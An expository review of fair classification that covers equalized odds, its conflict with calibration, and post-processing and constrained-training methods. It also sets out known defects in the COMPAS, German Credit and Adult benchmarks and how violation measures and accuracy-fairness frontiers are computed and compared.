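# How fair classifiers trade accuracy against equalized odds on benchmark tabular datasets

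## Group error rates and the methods that equalize them

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will not. Banks and courts use classifiers that a computer has learned from past records. These classifiers often make mistakes at different rates for different groups of people. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to narrow these differences, and most of its methods reduce accuracy somewhat.

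The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS more often rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, and more often rated white defendants who did reoffend as low risk (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). The developers replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, and that this was the proper test. Both sets of figures could be correct, because they measured different things.

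### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A bank deciding whether to lend knows some features of each applicant, X, such as income and credit history. The outcome, Y, which the bank cannot see in advance, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. A model trained on earlier loans uses the features to compute a score, R, that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank's decision, Ŷ, is 1 (lend) if R exceeds a threshold, t, and 0 (do not lend) otherwise. The accuracy of these decisions is the probability that Ŷ = Y.

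Suppose the score were the true probability of repayment given everything in X, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal score. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard result that the most accurate classifier lends exactly when this probability is above one half. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set a higher threshold.

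Accuracy combines two kinds of error that affect different people. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the same share among those who would default. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It starts at (0, 0), where the bank lends to nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it lends to everybody. A useless score gives a straight diagonal between those points, and a good score gives a curve that bends toward the upper left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random repayer has a higher score than a random defaulter.

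Convention determines which outcome is called "positive". In lending it is usually repayment, so a false positive is a bad loan. In criminal justice it is usually reoffending, so a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend.

### Equalized odds and the neighbouring criteria

Now let A stand for the protected attribute, the group membership (race or sex, for instance) across which one compares error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that the decision should be independent of A once the outcome Y is fixed. They named this requirement equalized odds. With two possible outcomes it comes to two equations, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

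P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first equation makes true positive rates equal across groups and the second does the same for false positive rates, so many authors call this error rate parity. In the lending case, group membership does not affect the chance of a loan among people who would repay, or among people who would default. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement from the same paper, keeps only the first equation. Working at the same time, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) arrived at much the same idea in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They called it "disparate mistreatment", a term that also covers gaps in the overall misclassification rate.

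Two other common criteria are demographic parity and calibration by group. Demographic parity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group, so the bank lends to an equal share of each, regardless of who would repay. Calibration by group applies to the score rather than the decision. It requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, so among applicants with a score of 0.7, seventy percent repay in every group. Ordinary training tends to produce approximate calibration by group, provided the model can infer group membership from the features. *Classification* illustrates this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts income from US census data. The model's calibration curves for the three largest racial groups nearly coincide.

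### Why accurate classifiers err unequally

A perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues counted this as a main advantage over demographic parity, which rules out the perfect classifier whenever groups repay at different rates.

Real scores leave uncertainty about who will repay. For example, a bank might give every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, where exactly 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers repay. The bank lends only to high scorers. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants but different numbers of high scorers.

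| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with score 0.8 | 700 | 300 |
| Applicants with score 0.2 | 300 | 700 |
| Applicants who would repay | 620 | 380 |
| True positive rate | 560/620 = 90% | 240/380 = 63% |
| False positive rate | 140/380 = 37% | 60/620 = 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The bank applies one threshold to a calibrated score, and its decisions are equally accurate in both groups. But people who would repay are far more likely to be refused in group b than in group a, because a larger share of group b's repayers have low scores. Equalizing both error rates exactly substantially reduces accuracy. The most accurate rule that uses only this score and the group is 71 percent accurate, and it would refuse about a fifth of group a's high scorers and lend to about a fifth of group b's low scorers, chosen at random.

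Economists call this phenomenon infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on where the decision maker sets the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the Broward County records, where 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. The model they fitted to these records ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a shared threshold the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

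A short piece of algebra shows how general the conflict is. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. The share of positive decisions that turn out correct, known as precision, is

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups have equal, nonzero error rates of this kind but different base rates, their precision must differ. The corresponding theorem for scores in *Classification* is that when base rates differ and no score value settles the outcome for certain, a score cannot be calibrated by group and also satisfy equalized odds. The Bayes-optimal score is calibrated by group, so it generally violates equalized odds. The theorem leaves open the possibility that one particular threshold on a calibrated score happens to give equal error rates, but nothing in ordinary training pushes toward such a coincidence.

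### The dispute over equalizing

Researchers disagree about whether to equalize error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is usually a mistake. In their Broward County example, society is willing to detain four people to prevent one additional violent crime, so the best detention threshold is a 25 percent risk. Equalizing false positive rates while giving up as little utility as possible changes the threshold to 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. The first is too strict, and the second is too lenient, which harms Black communities if the victims of crime mostly come from the offender's own community. The expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), extends the criticism to many formal fairness criteria. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required equal error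 rates from pretrial risk assessments.

Defenders reply that unequal error rates show who bears the burden of a model's uncertainty, often a group with a history of disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues add that if a lender must equalize error rates, poor predictions for a minority cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to collect better data. This incentive is less reliable when only false positive rates must be equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalized the two groups' rates by making the risk scores of black defendants less informative, until they were barely better than chance (AUC 0.57). Equalized odds rules out this method because it also constrains true positive rates, but the objection about thresholds still applies. Even Hardt and colleagues present their criterion as a way to find possible problems, and say that satisfying it does not establish whether a model is fair. Experiments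 on the tradeoff between accuracy and error rates measure the effects of equalizing those rates, without testing whether they should be equalized.

### Where a method can intervene

Methods for equalizing group error rates fall into three types. Pre-processing alters the training data so that models fitted to it will err more evenly across groups. Constrained training, also called in-processing, fits the model under an explicit fairness constraint or penalty. Post-processing keeps the trained model unchanged but changes how its scores become decisions. Constrained training has been the most popular. Of the 341 publications covered by the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used it, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some publications counted more than once. The approaches are less separate in theory. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification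 with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use each of the three approaches to seek the smallest classification error that a fairness constraint allows.

Constrained training can in principle reach the highest accuracy because it optimizes the model subject to the constraint, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline and often works only for certain kinds of models. Post-processing works on any model that outputs a score, including one the developer cannot retrain, but in its usual form it treats people with the same score differently depending on their group.

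Much of the experimental work uses two methods to represent these alternatives. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets a separate threshold for each group and randomizes some decisions where thresholds alone cannot equalize both error rates. Zafar and colleagues instead constrain training. Directly limiting the gap in error rates makes the optimization hard to solve, so they limit the covariance between the protected attribute and how far misclassified people fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Their classifier needs the protected attribute only during training. They object to group thresholds because these require it at decision time, when privacy rules may keep it from the decision maker or discrimination law may forbid its use.

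Early papers gave very different impressions of how much performance is lost by equalizing error rates. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender who profits only from borrowers with less than an 18 percent risk of default. The lender kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all races, 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity. Zafar and colleagues reported that their constraint removed unequal error rates "often at a small cost in terms of accuracy". These results do not contradict each other, because one team measured profit and the other accuracy, on different data, but they leave open how much accuracy is lost under equalized odds on a typical dataset.

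In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and concluded that setting group thresholds on the most accurate available model matched or beat every other method they could run. They were testing the assumption, held by many researchers, that such a simple method must be inferior to those that build fairness into training. The ranking could change with the dataset, the underlying learner, whether the classifier may use the protected attribute when it decides, or merely the random split of the data into training and test sets.

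## The benchmark datasets and their defects

Most research on fair classification relies on a few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found 226 datasets in them. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once.

Each row in these three datasets describes one person. Adult holds answers to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset consists of the records behind ProPublica's investigation, and the task is to predict which defendants police would arrest again within two years. German Credit describes bank loans from the 1970s.

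In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built a modern alternative from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, folktables, defines five prediction tasks, each available for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. Cruz and Hardt plotted their frontiers for the five national 2018 datasets, with race as the protected attribute. They also used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US government survey of health care use.

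The figures below for Adult and the ACS tasks come from Ding and colleagues. The COMPAS figures come from Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the German Credit figures from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), and the MEPS figures from *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) by Simson, Fabris and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source and year | Rows | Outcome to predict | Usual protected attribute | Share of rows in the larger class |
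|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US Current Population Survey, 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex or race | about 76% |
| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | 7,214 | Rearrest within two years | Race | 55% |
| German Credit | Bank loans, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | Borrower keeps to the contract | Age or sex | 70% |
| ACSIncome | ACS, 2018 | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | Race | 63.1% |
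| ACSPublicCoverage | ACS, 2018 | 1,138,289 | Public health insurance, among low earners under 65 | Race | 70.2% |
| ACSMobility | ACS, 2018 | 620,937 | Same address a year earlier, ages 18 to 35 | Race | 73.6% |
| ACSEmployment | ACS, 2018 | 3,236,107 | Employment | Race | 56.7% |
| ACSTravelTime | ACS, 2018 | 1,466,648 | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Race | 56.3% |
| MEPS | Three survey panels, 2015–2016 | about 49,000 | Heavy use of medical care | Race | – |

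Base rates differ widely between groups. In 1994 about 24 percent of Americans with an income earned more than $50,000, but about 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women did. In the COMPAS data the rearrest rate is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. On ACSIncome, a model that Ding and colleagues trained without a fairness constraint predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for white people than for Black people, which suggests that base rates differ widely there too.

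The last column of the table limits how steep a frontier can be. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are both 0 or both 1 in every group. If it always predicts the larger class, its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. The best fair classifier therefore loses at most the difference between that share and the accuracy of the best unconstrained model. On ACSMobility, gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) is 75.7 percent accurate, so exact equalized odds need not lower accuracy by more than 2.1 points. On ACSEmployment it is 78.5 percent accurate, and the loss could be as large as 21.8 points. This is partly why fairness can seem to reduce accuracy very little on one dataset and a lot on another.

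### Rearrest as a label in COMPAS

Equalized odds compares people who have the same outcome, so it depends on a correct record of that outcome. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the COMPAS data cannot provide one. The quantity of interest is new offences, but the dataset records rearrests. The chance that an offence leads to an arrest varies with where police patrol, and therefore with race.

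Unequal arrest rates can make a classifier that satisfies equalized odds appear to violate it. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and 50 people in each group reoffend. In both groups, the classifier flags 60 percent of the reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else. Police arrest every reoffender in group a but only half of those in group b, regardless of whether the classifier flagged them. Group b then has 75 people with no recorded rearrest: 50 who did not reoffend, of whom the classifier flagged 10, and 25 who reoffended but were not arrested, of whom it flagged 15. The measured false positive rate is therefore 25/75, or 33 percent, in group b and 20 percent in group a. This is a measured violation of 13 percentage points when there is no true violation, and a method that removed it would make the true error rates unequal.

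Bao and colleagues describe further problems. Past arrests, a main input to the predictions, reflect the same policing patterns as the outcome. Officials often assign a defendant's race, sometimes inconsistently, and the COMPAS categories treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. Rearrest can be observed only for people a court has released, so the data omit an unknown part of the people a pretrial tool would assess. A better algorithm cannot fix these problems, because no reliable record of actual offending exists to correct the labels against.

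ProPublica's records ended in March 2016, so a two-year follow-up required a COMPAS assessment before April 2014. Barenstein found that ProPublica applied this cutoff to people who did not reoffend but kept 998 people who were assessed later and did reoffend. This error raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent overall, from 43 to 51 percent for Black defendants, and from 30 to 39 percent for white defendants.

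The correction leaves ProPublica's central finding intact. The false positive rate of the COMPAS score stays at 44.8 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants, because this rate depends only on people who were not rearrested. The false negative rate barely changes, since the extra defendants had scores similar to those of the other people who reoffended. Overall accuracy rises from 65.4 to 65.8 percent.

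The error affects the frontier between accuracy and equalized odds more than it affects these rates. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested satisfies equalized odds, and it is 54.9 percent accurate in the published data but 63.8 percent in the corrected data. The COMPAS score's accuracy advantage over that rule therefore shrinks from 10.4 percentage points to 2.1. A newly trained model might do better than the COMPAS score, but its frontier would shift for the same reason. Studies that use ProPublica's file as published may therefore overstate how much accuracy a classifier can lose by satisfying equalized odds.

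### Group membership and size in German Credit

German Credit has 1,000 rows, too few to measure group error rates well. A test set of 300 rows would contain about 90 bad loans. Even if two groups had 45 each, the difference between their error rates on those loans would have a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points when the rates are near one half. An apparent improvement of a few points could easily be noise.

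The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and one feature is whether the borrower had a registered telephone landline. Bad loans are oversampled and make up 30 percent of the rows, far more than their share of the bank's lending. This changes a fixed classifier's accuracy, and therefore which threshold looks best, but it does not bias the true and false positive rates, which are computed separately for good and bad loans.

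Severe errors in the documentation of the German Credit dataset undermine many of the results obtained on it. The statistician Ulrike Grömping found the errors and published a corrected version, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes. The variable that researchers had used for sex combines sex with marital status, and single men share a code with women who are not single, so researchers cannot reliably recover a borrower's sex from it. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers, several of them from 2021, that nevertheless used sex as the protected attribute in this dataset. The violations those papers measured are therefore not gaps between men and women.

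### The income cutoff in Adult

Adult is larger and comes from a careful survey, but its task is unusual because the $50,000 income cutoff is far above the 1994 US median of $26,000. Almost all the Black people and women in the data fall below the cutoff. A standard logistic regression is 85 percent accurate overall but 91.4 percent accurate for Black people and 92.7 percent accurate for women, because predicting a low income for them is nearly always correct. Models often perform worse on disadvantaged groups, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy here would be misled.

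To test whether the income cutoff mattered, Ding and colleagues reconstructed Adult from the original survey. They matched 13 of its 15 variables exactly and recovered each person's income in dollars, which Adult records only as above or below $50,000. They varied the cutoff from about $6,000 to $70,000. At each value, they trained a gradient boosting model and applied a pre-processing method, a constrained-training method and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method.

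The accuracy lost in reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity was much larger at income cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high cutoffs, so few people had a positive outcome that uncertainty in the true positive rates made the methods hard to compare. The experiment did not enforce equalized odds, but equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so the best classifier that satisfies it loses at least as much accuracy as the best one that satisfies equal opportunity at the same cutoff. Fairness constraints therefore probably reduce accuracy less on the standard version of Adult, which uses the $50,000 cutoff, than they would on a more balanced income task.

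ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can replace Adult directly, although rising incomes have brought that figure closer to the middle of the distribution. The prediction task still differs between states because the cutoff falls at a different point in each state's income distribution. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper on documenting data preparation, applied the standard ACSIncome filters to 2015 data and found median incomes of $36,000 in California, $45,000 in Connecticut and $31,100 in Utah.

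The accuracy lost by enforcing fairness also varies by state. When Ding and colleagues used post-processing to enforce demographic parity on ACSIncome, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where they trained it often violated it in other states. Results varied less over time. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but the size of its demographic parity violation hardly changed.

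More data did not narrow the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people. The rates were 58.0 percent and 46.5 percent in the reconstructed 1994 data, a difference of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome for 2018, which has over 30 times as many rows, the difference was 14.8 points. The ACS tasks therefore reduce sampling error but still leave a large disparity for a fairness method to remove. However, all the data are from the United States, and the task of predicting commuting time does not match any decision that institutions make about people.

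### How rankings change with the dataset

Simson and colleagues tested the effect of dataset choice on a larger scale. Their corpus, FairGround, contains 44 tabular datasets and software that prepares them in a standard way. They paired the datasets with different protected attributes to create 136 scenarios. They then ran seven fairness methods and an unconstrained logistic regression on five random splits of each scenario, producing 5,440 models.

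No method was consistently best. Many interventions changed a performance or fairness measure by no more than 0.01, and methods that ranked well in one scenario often ranked poorly in another. Each of the seven methods had the smallest equalized-odds difference on at least one dataset in the full corpus, but only four ever did on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the three datasets researchers usually test on.

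This count exaggerates the instability somewhat, since a method has more chances to win when there are more datasets. The 44 datasets are also not independent, because they include three versions of COMPAS, four of German Credit and ten datasets from folktables. The formula the paper prints for equalized-odds difference covers only true positive rates, so it measures equal opportunity.

The rankings do not contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat the alternatives, because they are based on violation alone, and a method can have the smallest violation by giving up a lot of accuracy. Simson and colleagues also leave unclear which post-processing method they ran. They describe the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but their results table lists "CalibratedEqOdds", which is the name of a different procedure in the toolkit they used.

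Researchers refer to datasets by name, but one name can cover several versions of the data. The source of the popular Bank Marketing data offers four files with different rows and columns. FairGround's copy of Adult has 32,560 rows, about two thirds of the full dataset, and its two-year COMPAS file has 6,172 rows, where Barenstein started from 7,214. ACSEmployment has 3.2 million rows in Ding and colleagues' paper and 2.3 million in Cruz and Hardt's. Researchers must also decide how to fill in missing values and whether to merge small groups, and papers do not always report these choices.

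### Comparability as a defence

The old datasets remain popular despite these criticisms. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that combine group fairness with the principle of treating similar individuals alike. Of the 16 works it compares, nine used Adult, nine German Credit and eight COMPAS. Eight of the ten works from 2023 or later used at least one of the three, and none used the ACS tasks. The sample is small and specialized, but it gives no sign that researchers in that area have moved away from the old datasets.

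The usual defence is that a new method needs a comparison with earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which extends a method first demonstrated on COMPAS, accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues and presents its COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with the earlier work. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may reject a paper that omits a standard benchmark, and that authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. They still advise against using COMPAS as a generic test and suggest well-designed simulations instead.

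The defence is reasonable when researchers run the old and new methods on the same file with the same preparation. It is much weaker when they copy numbers from an earlier paper, because two results on "COMPAS" may come from different rows. But researchers who can rerun the older method can usually run it on other data too, as Cruz and Hardt did with five existing fairness methods on the ACS tasks. The old datasets are hardest to replace when the older method has no working code. Only 56 percent of the methods in the 2026 review have public code, and for the others the published results on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit may be the only ones available to compare against.

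## How the violation is measured and the frontier drawn

Two papers that use the same rows of a dataset can still report violations that are not comparable, because researchers combine the gaps between groups into one number in different ways. A constructed example shows how much the numbers can differ. A classifier accepts or rejects 1,400 applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
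|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (Y = 1) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Positives accepted | 320 | 60 | 380 |
| Negatives (Y = 0) | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Negatives accepted | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The classifier is right about 800 people in group A and 330 in group B, so its accuracy is 1,130/1,400, or 0.807.

### Formulas for the violation

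The most common formula takes the largest gap between any two groups, in whichever of the two rates differs more:

max over groups a, b of max(|TPR_a − TPR_b|, |FPR_a − FPR_b|)

Here the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the violation is 0.20. Cruz and Hardt use this formula, and "violation" below means this quantity unless a study used a different measure.

A second formula averages the two gaps:

½ (|TPR_a − TPR_b| + |FPR_a − FPR_b|)

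This gives 0.15. IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, calls it the average odds error.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group:

max over groups a of max(|TPR_a − TPR|, |FPR_a − FPR|)

The overall true positive rate is 0.76, and group B's rate is 0.16 below it. No other deviation is larger, so the violation is 0.16. This formula depends on group sizes. Group A has 80 percent of the positives, so the overall rate is closer to group A's rate, and group B's rate differs from it by 80 percent of the gap between the two groups. If the groups had equal numbers of positives, the same group rates would give a violation of 0.10.

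The average gap and the largest deviation both lie between half the largest gap and the full largest gap. The choice of measure can therefore change the reported violation by up to a factor of two, which is enough to hide a difference between two fairness methods or create a spurious one. It can also reverse a ranking. A classifier with gaps of 0.20 and 0 looks worse than one with gaps of 0.15 and 0.15 by the largest gap, but better by the average.

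The name of a measure does not always identify the formula a paper used. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn has a function called "equalized odds difference" with two options. One sets whether the function takes the larger gap or the mean, and the other sets whether it compares groups with each other or with the overall rate. In the example, the four combinations of these options give 0.20, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.11.

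Another measure in AIF360, the "average odds difference", averages signed gaps, so opposite gaps cancel. Suppose the classifier accepted 120 of group B's negatives instead of 30. Group B would then have a true positive rate 0.20 lower than group A's and a false positive rate 0.20 higher. The classifier would be less accurate for group B on both rates, yet the signed average would be zero, which the documentation describes as equality of odds. Cruz objected to this in AIF360's public issue tracker in April 2024. Fairlearn's developers had noticed the cancellation while discussing whether to add their own average, in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. They chose to average absolute gaps, and one of them recommended computing the two error rates separately in any case.

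### Why more groups mean a larger violation

With more than two groups, the largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Adding a group can widen this gap but never narrow it. Splitting a group has the same effect, because the original group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts. On ACSIncome, the most accurate classifier in Cruz and Hardt's experiments had a violation of 0.16 when the data covered only white and Black people, and 0.38 when it also covered Asian people and people of some other race.

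Chance also widens the measured gap. If a classifier has a true positive rate of exactly 0.80 in every group, and the test set contains 50 positives from each, the measured gap will still average about 0.06 with two groups, 0.13 with five and 0.17 with ten. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and tested six summaries of disparity, including the largest gap and the largest deviation from the average of the groups. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the number of groups increased and each group became smaller.

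A very small group can determine the measured violation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) measured a gradient boosting model on COMPAS with six racial groups and found a violation of 1.000, the largest possible value. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those eight people, the violation was 0.296. Small groups also distorted comparisons before and after a fairness intervention. Post-processing for demographic parity seemed to widen the gap for four of six models on COMPAS and ACS income data, but it narrowed the gap for all six once Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records.

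Researchers usually avoid the problem by leaving out the smaller groups. Cruz and Hardt kept the four largest racial groups in the ACS data, and Agarwal and colleagues kept only white and Black defendants in COMPAS. This makes the measured violation more stable, but it no longer covers how the classifier treats the people left out. Lum and colleagues propose a measure that can include small groups. It takes the variance of the group rates and subtracts the part that sampling error would produce. When they tried it on Adult with five racial groups, the uncorrected variance indicated a clear disparity in true positive rates, but the confidence interval for the corrected variance included zero.

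### Dominance and the frontier

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate, has no larger a violation, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The accuracy-fairness frontier, which many papers call the "Pareto front", consists of the classifiers that no other available classifier dominates.

Suppose a bank can choose among four classifiers for the 1,400 applicants:

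| Classifier | Accuracy | Violation | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, the one described above | 0.807 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Q | 0.780 | 0.05 | Yes |
| S | 0.770 | 0.12 | No, because Q dominates it |
| Reject everyone | 0.643 | 0 | Yes |

None of P, Q and rejecting everyone beats another on both accuracy and violation, so a bank choosing among them would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller violation. The frontier also depends on which classifiers are available. A new one with an accuracy of 0.81 and a violation of 0.04 would remove both P and Q from it. A measured frontier therefore reflects what researchers managed to train, which may be well below the theoretical optimum.

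### Choices that change the frontier's shape

Researchers obtain the points of a frontier in several ways. Cruz and Hardt adjusted a single model's decisions to meet a series of limits r on the violation, from zero up to the model's own violation in steps of 0.01. For each competing method, they drew the frontier from 50 models trained with randomly chosen settings. Agarwal and colleagues reran their training algorithm with different limits on the violation. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) builds its frontier from one training run, saving the model after each pass through the data if no earlier model dominates it.

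These procedures produce different curves even when the methods are equally good. A single adjustable model gives evenly spaced points, while a collection of separately trained models leaves gaps between them. A larger collection is also more likely to include a good model. For many fair classifiers there is no known relation between the training settings and the resulting tradeoff, as *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) points out, so researchers can fill the gaps only by training more models.

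Many plots connect the points with straight lines, and a decision maker can reach the points on such a line by randomizing between the classifiers at its ends. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant, using P for heads and rejecting the applicant for tails, it halves every rate in the table. The accuracy is then 0.725 and the violation is 0.10, midway between P and rejecting everyone. In general, mixing two classifiers gives the weighted average of their accuracies and a violation no larger than the weighted average of their violations. The violation can be smaller than that average if one classifier favours group A and the other group B.

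Randomly mixing a classifier with one that rejects everyone reduces the violation, but post-processing that treats the two groups differently loses less accuracy. The same logic applies to more useful mixtures. Agarwal and colleagues allow random mixtures because they improve the tradeoff, and they plot the convex envelope of their classifiers, which is the outer boundary that mixtures can reach. A bank that refuses to decide loans by chance can use only the individual classifiers, so its frontier should be drawn as a staircase, since straight lines between the points would show tradeoffs it can't achieve.

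Selecting the frontier's models by their test results also makes the frontier too optimistic, because some models score well by luck. If 50 models were all truly 80 percent accurate and made independent errors on a test set of 2,000 people, the best would score about 82 percent. Real models make many of the same errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but not zero. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) selects its frontier this way, using the test results of every model evaluated in a run.

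The sound procedure is to select models on separate validation data and then plot their test results, even if some of the selected points turn out to be dominated. Cruz and Hardt chose their single model on validation data but plotted all 1,000 candidates by their test results. If anything, this favoured the competing methods, because the plot included candidates that did well on the test data by luck.

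Group thresholds need to be set on validation data rather than training data. Narla set them for a random forest on its own training records, which it already classified almost perfectly. On new MEPS records, these thresholds raised the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.253. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records instead, the gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037.

The axis ranges affect how severe a tradeoff looks. Agarwal and colleagues observed that classification error varied much less than the violation on all their datasets. Plotting both axes from 0 to 1 would make almost every frontier look flat, while showing only accuracies between 0.78 and 0.81 would make the drop between P and Q look steep. Zooming in helps readers compare good methods but can hide poor ones. In Cruz and Hardt's plots, for example, models based on logistic regression are missing from the close-ups and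 appear only in the wider plots in the appendix.

Some studies replace accuracy with another measure of performance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it gives positives and negatives equal weight regardless of their numbers. Moving from P to rejecting everyone lowers accuracy by 16 points but lowers balanced accuracy by 30, from 0.797 to 0.50. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) instead uses the decision maker's utility, which can reflect the different costs of making a bad loan and turning down a good one.

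It is hard to tell how much accuracy a fairness constraint removes when a study also changes how it sets thresholds. Narla compared ordinary models, which used the default threshold, with post-processed models whose thresholds maximized balanced accuracy. On a law school dataset, accuracy fell by 0.159 for gradient boosting under demographic parity. Some of this loss would have occurred without any fairness constraint, because the objective had changed too. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would have required an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which the study did not include.

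### Summaries of a whole frontier

Studies that compare many methods on many datasets often summarize each frontier as one number, usually the hypervolume, which for two objectives is an area. Researchers pick a reference point with low accuracy and a high violation, draw a rectangle from it to each point on the frontier, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together. If every point on one frontier is dominated by a point on another, the second frontier has the larger area. A larger area does not imply such dominance, however, because frontiers can cross.

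The reference point can decide which of two crossing frontiers wins. Suppose one method produces only classifier P and another produces only Q.

| Reference point | Area for P | Area for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.5, violation 1 | 0.307 × 0.80 = 0.246 | 0.280 × 0.95 = 0.266 |
| Accuracy 0.7, violation 1 | 0.107 × 0.80 = 0.086 | 0.080 × 0.95 = 0.076 |

Q is better by the first reference point and P by the second, although neither classifier has changed.

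There is no standard reference point for computing hypervolume. *FairRF* (2026) takes the worst value of each measure on any frontier in the comparison and adds 0.5, so adding a bad method can change every other method's score. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rescales the objectives and places the point slightly beyond a corner of the rescaled plot. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) uses a point that favours fairness, on the grounds that fairness is harder to optimize. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers use the same violation formula.

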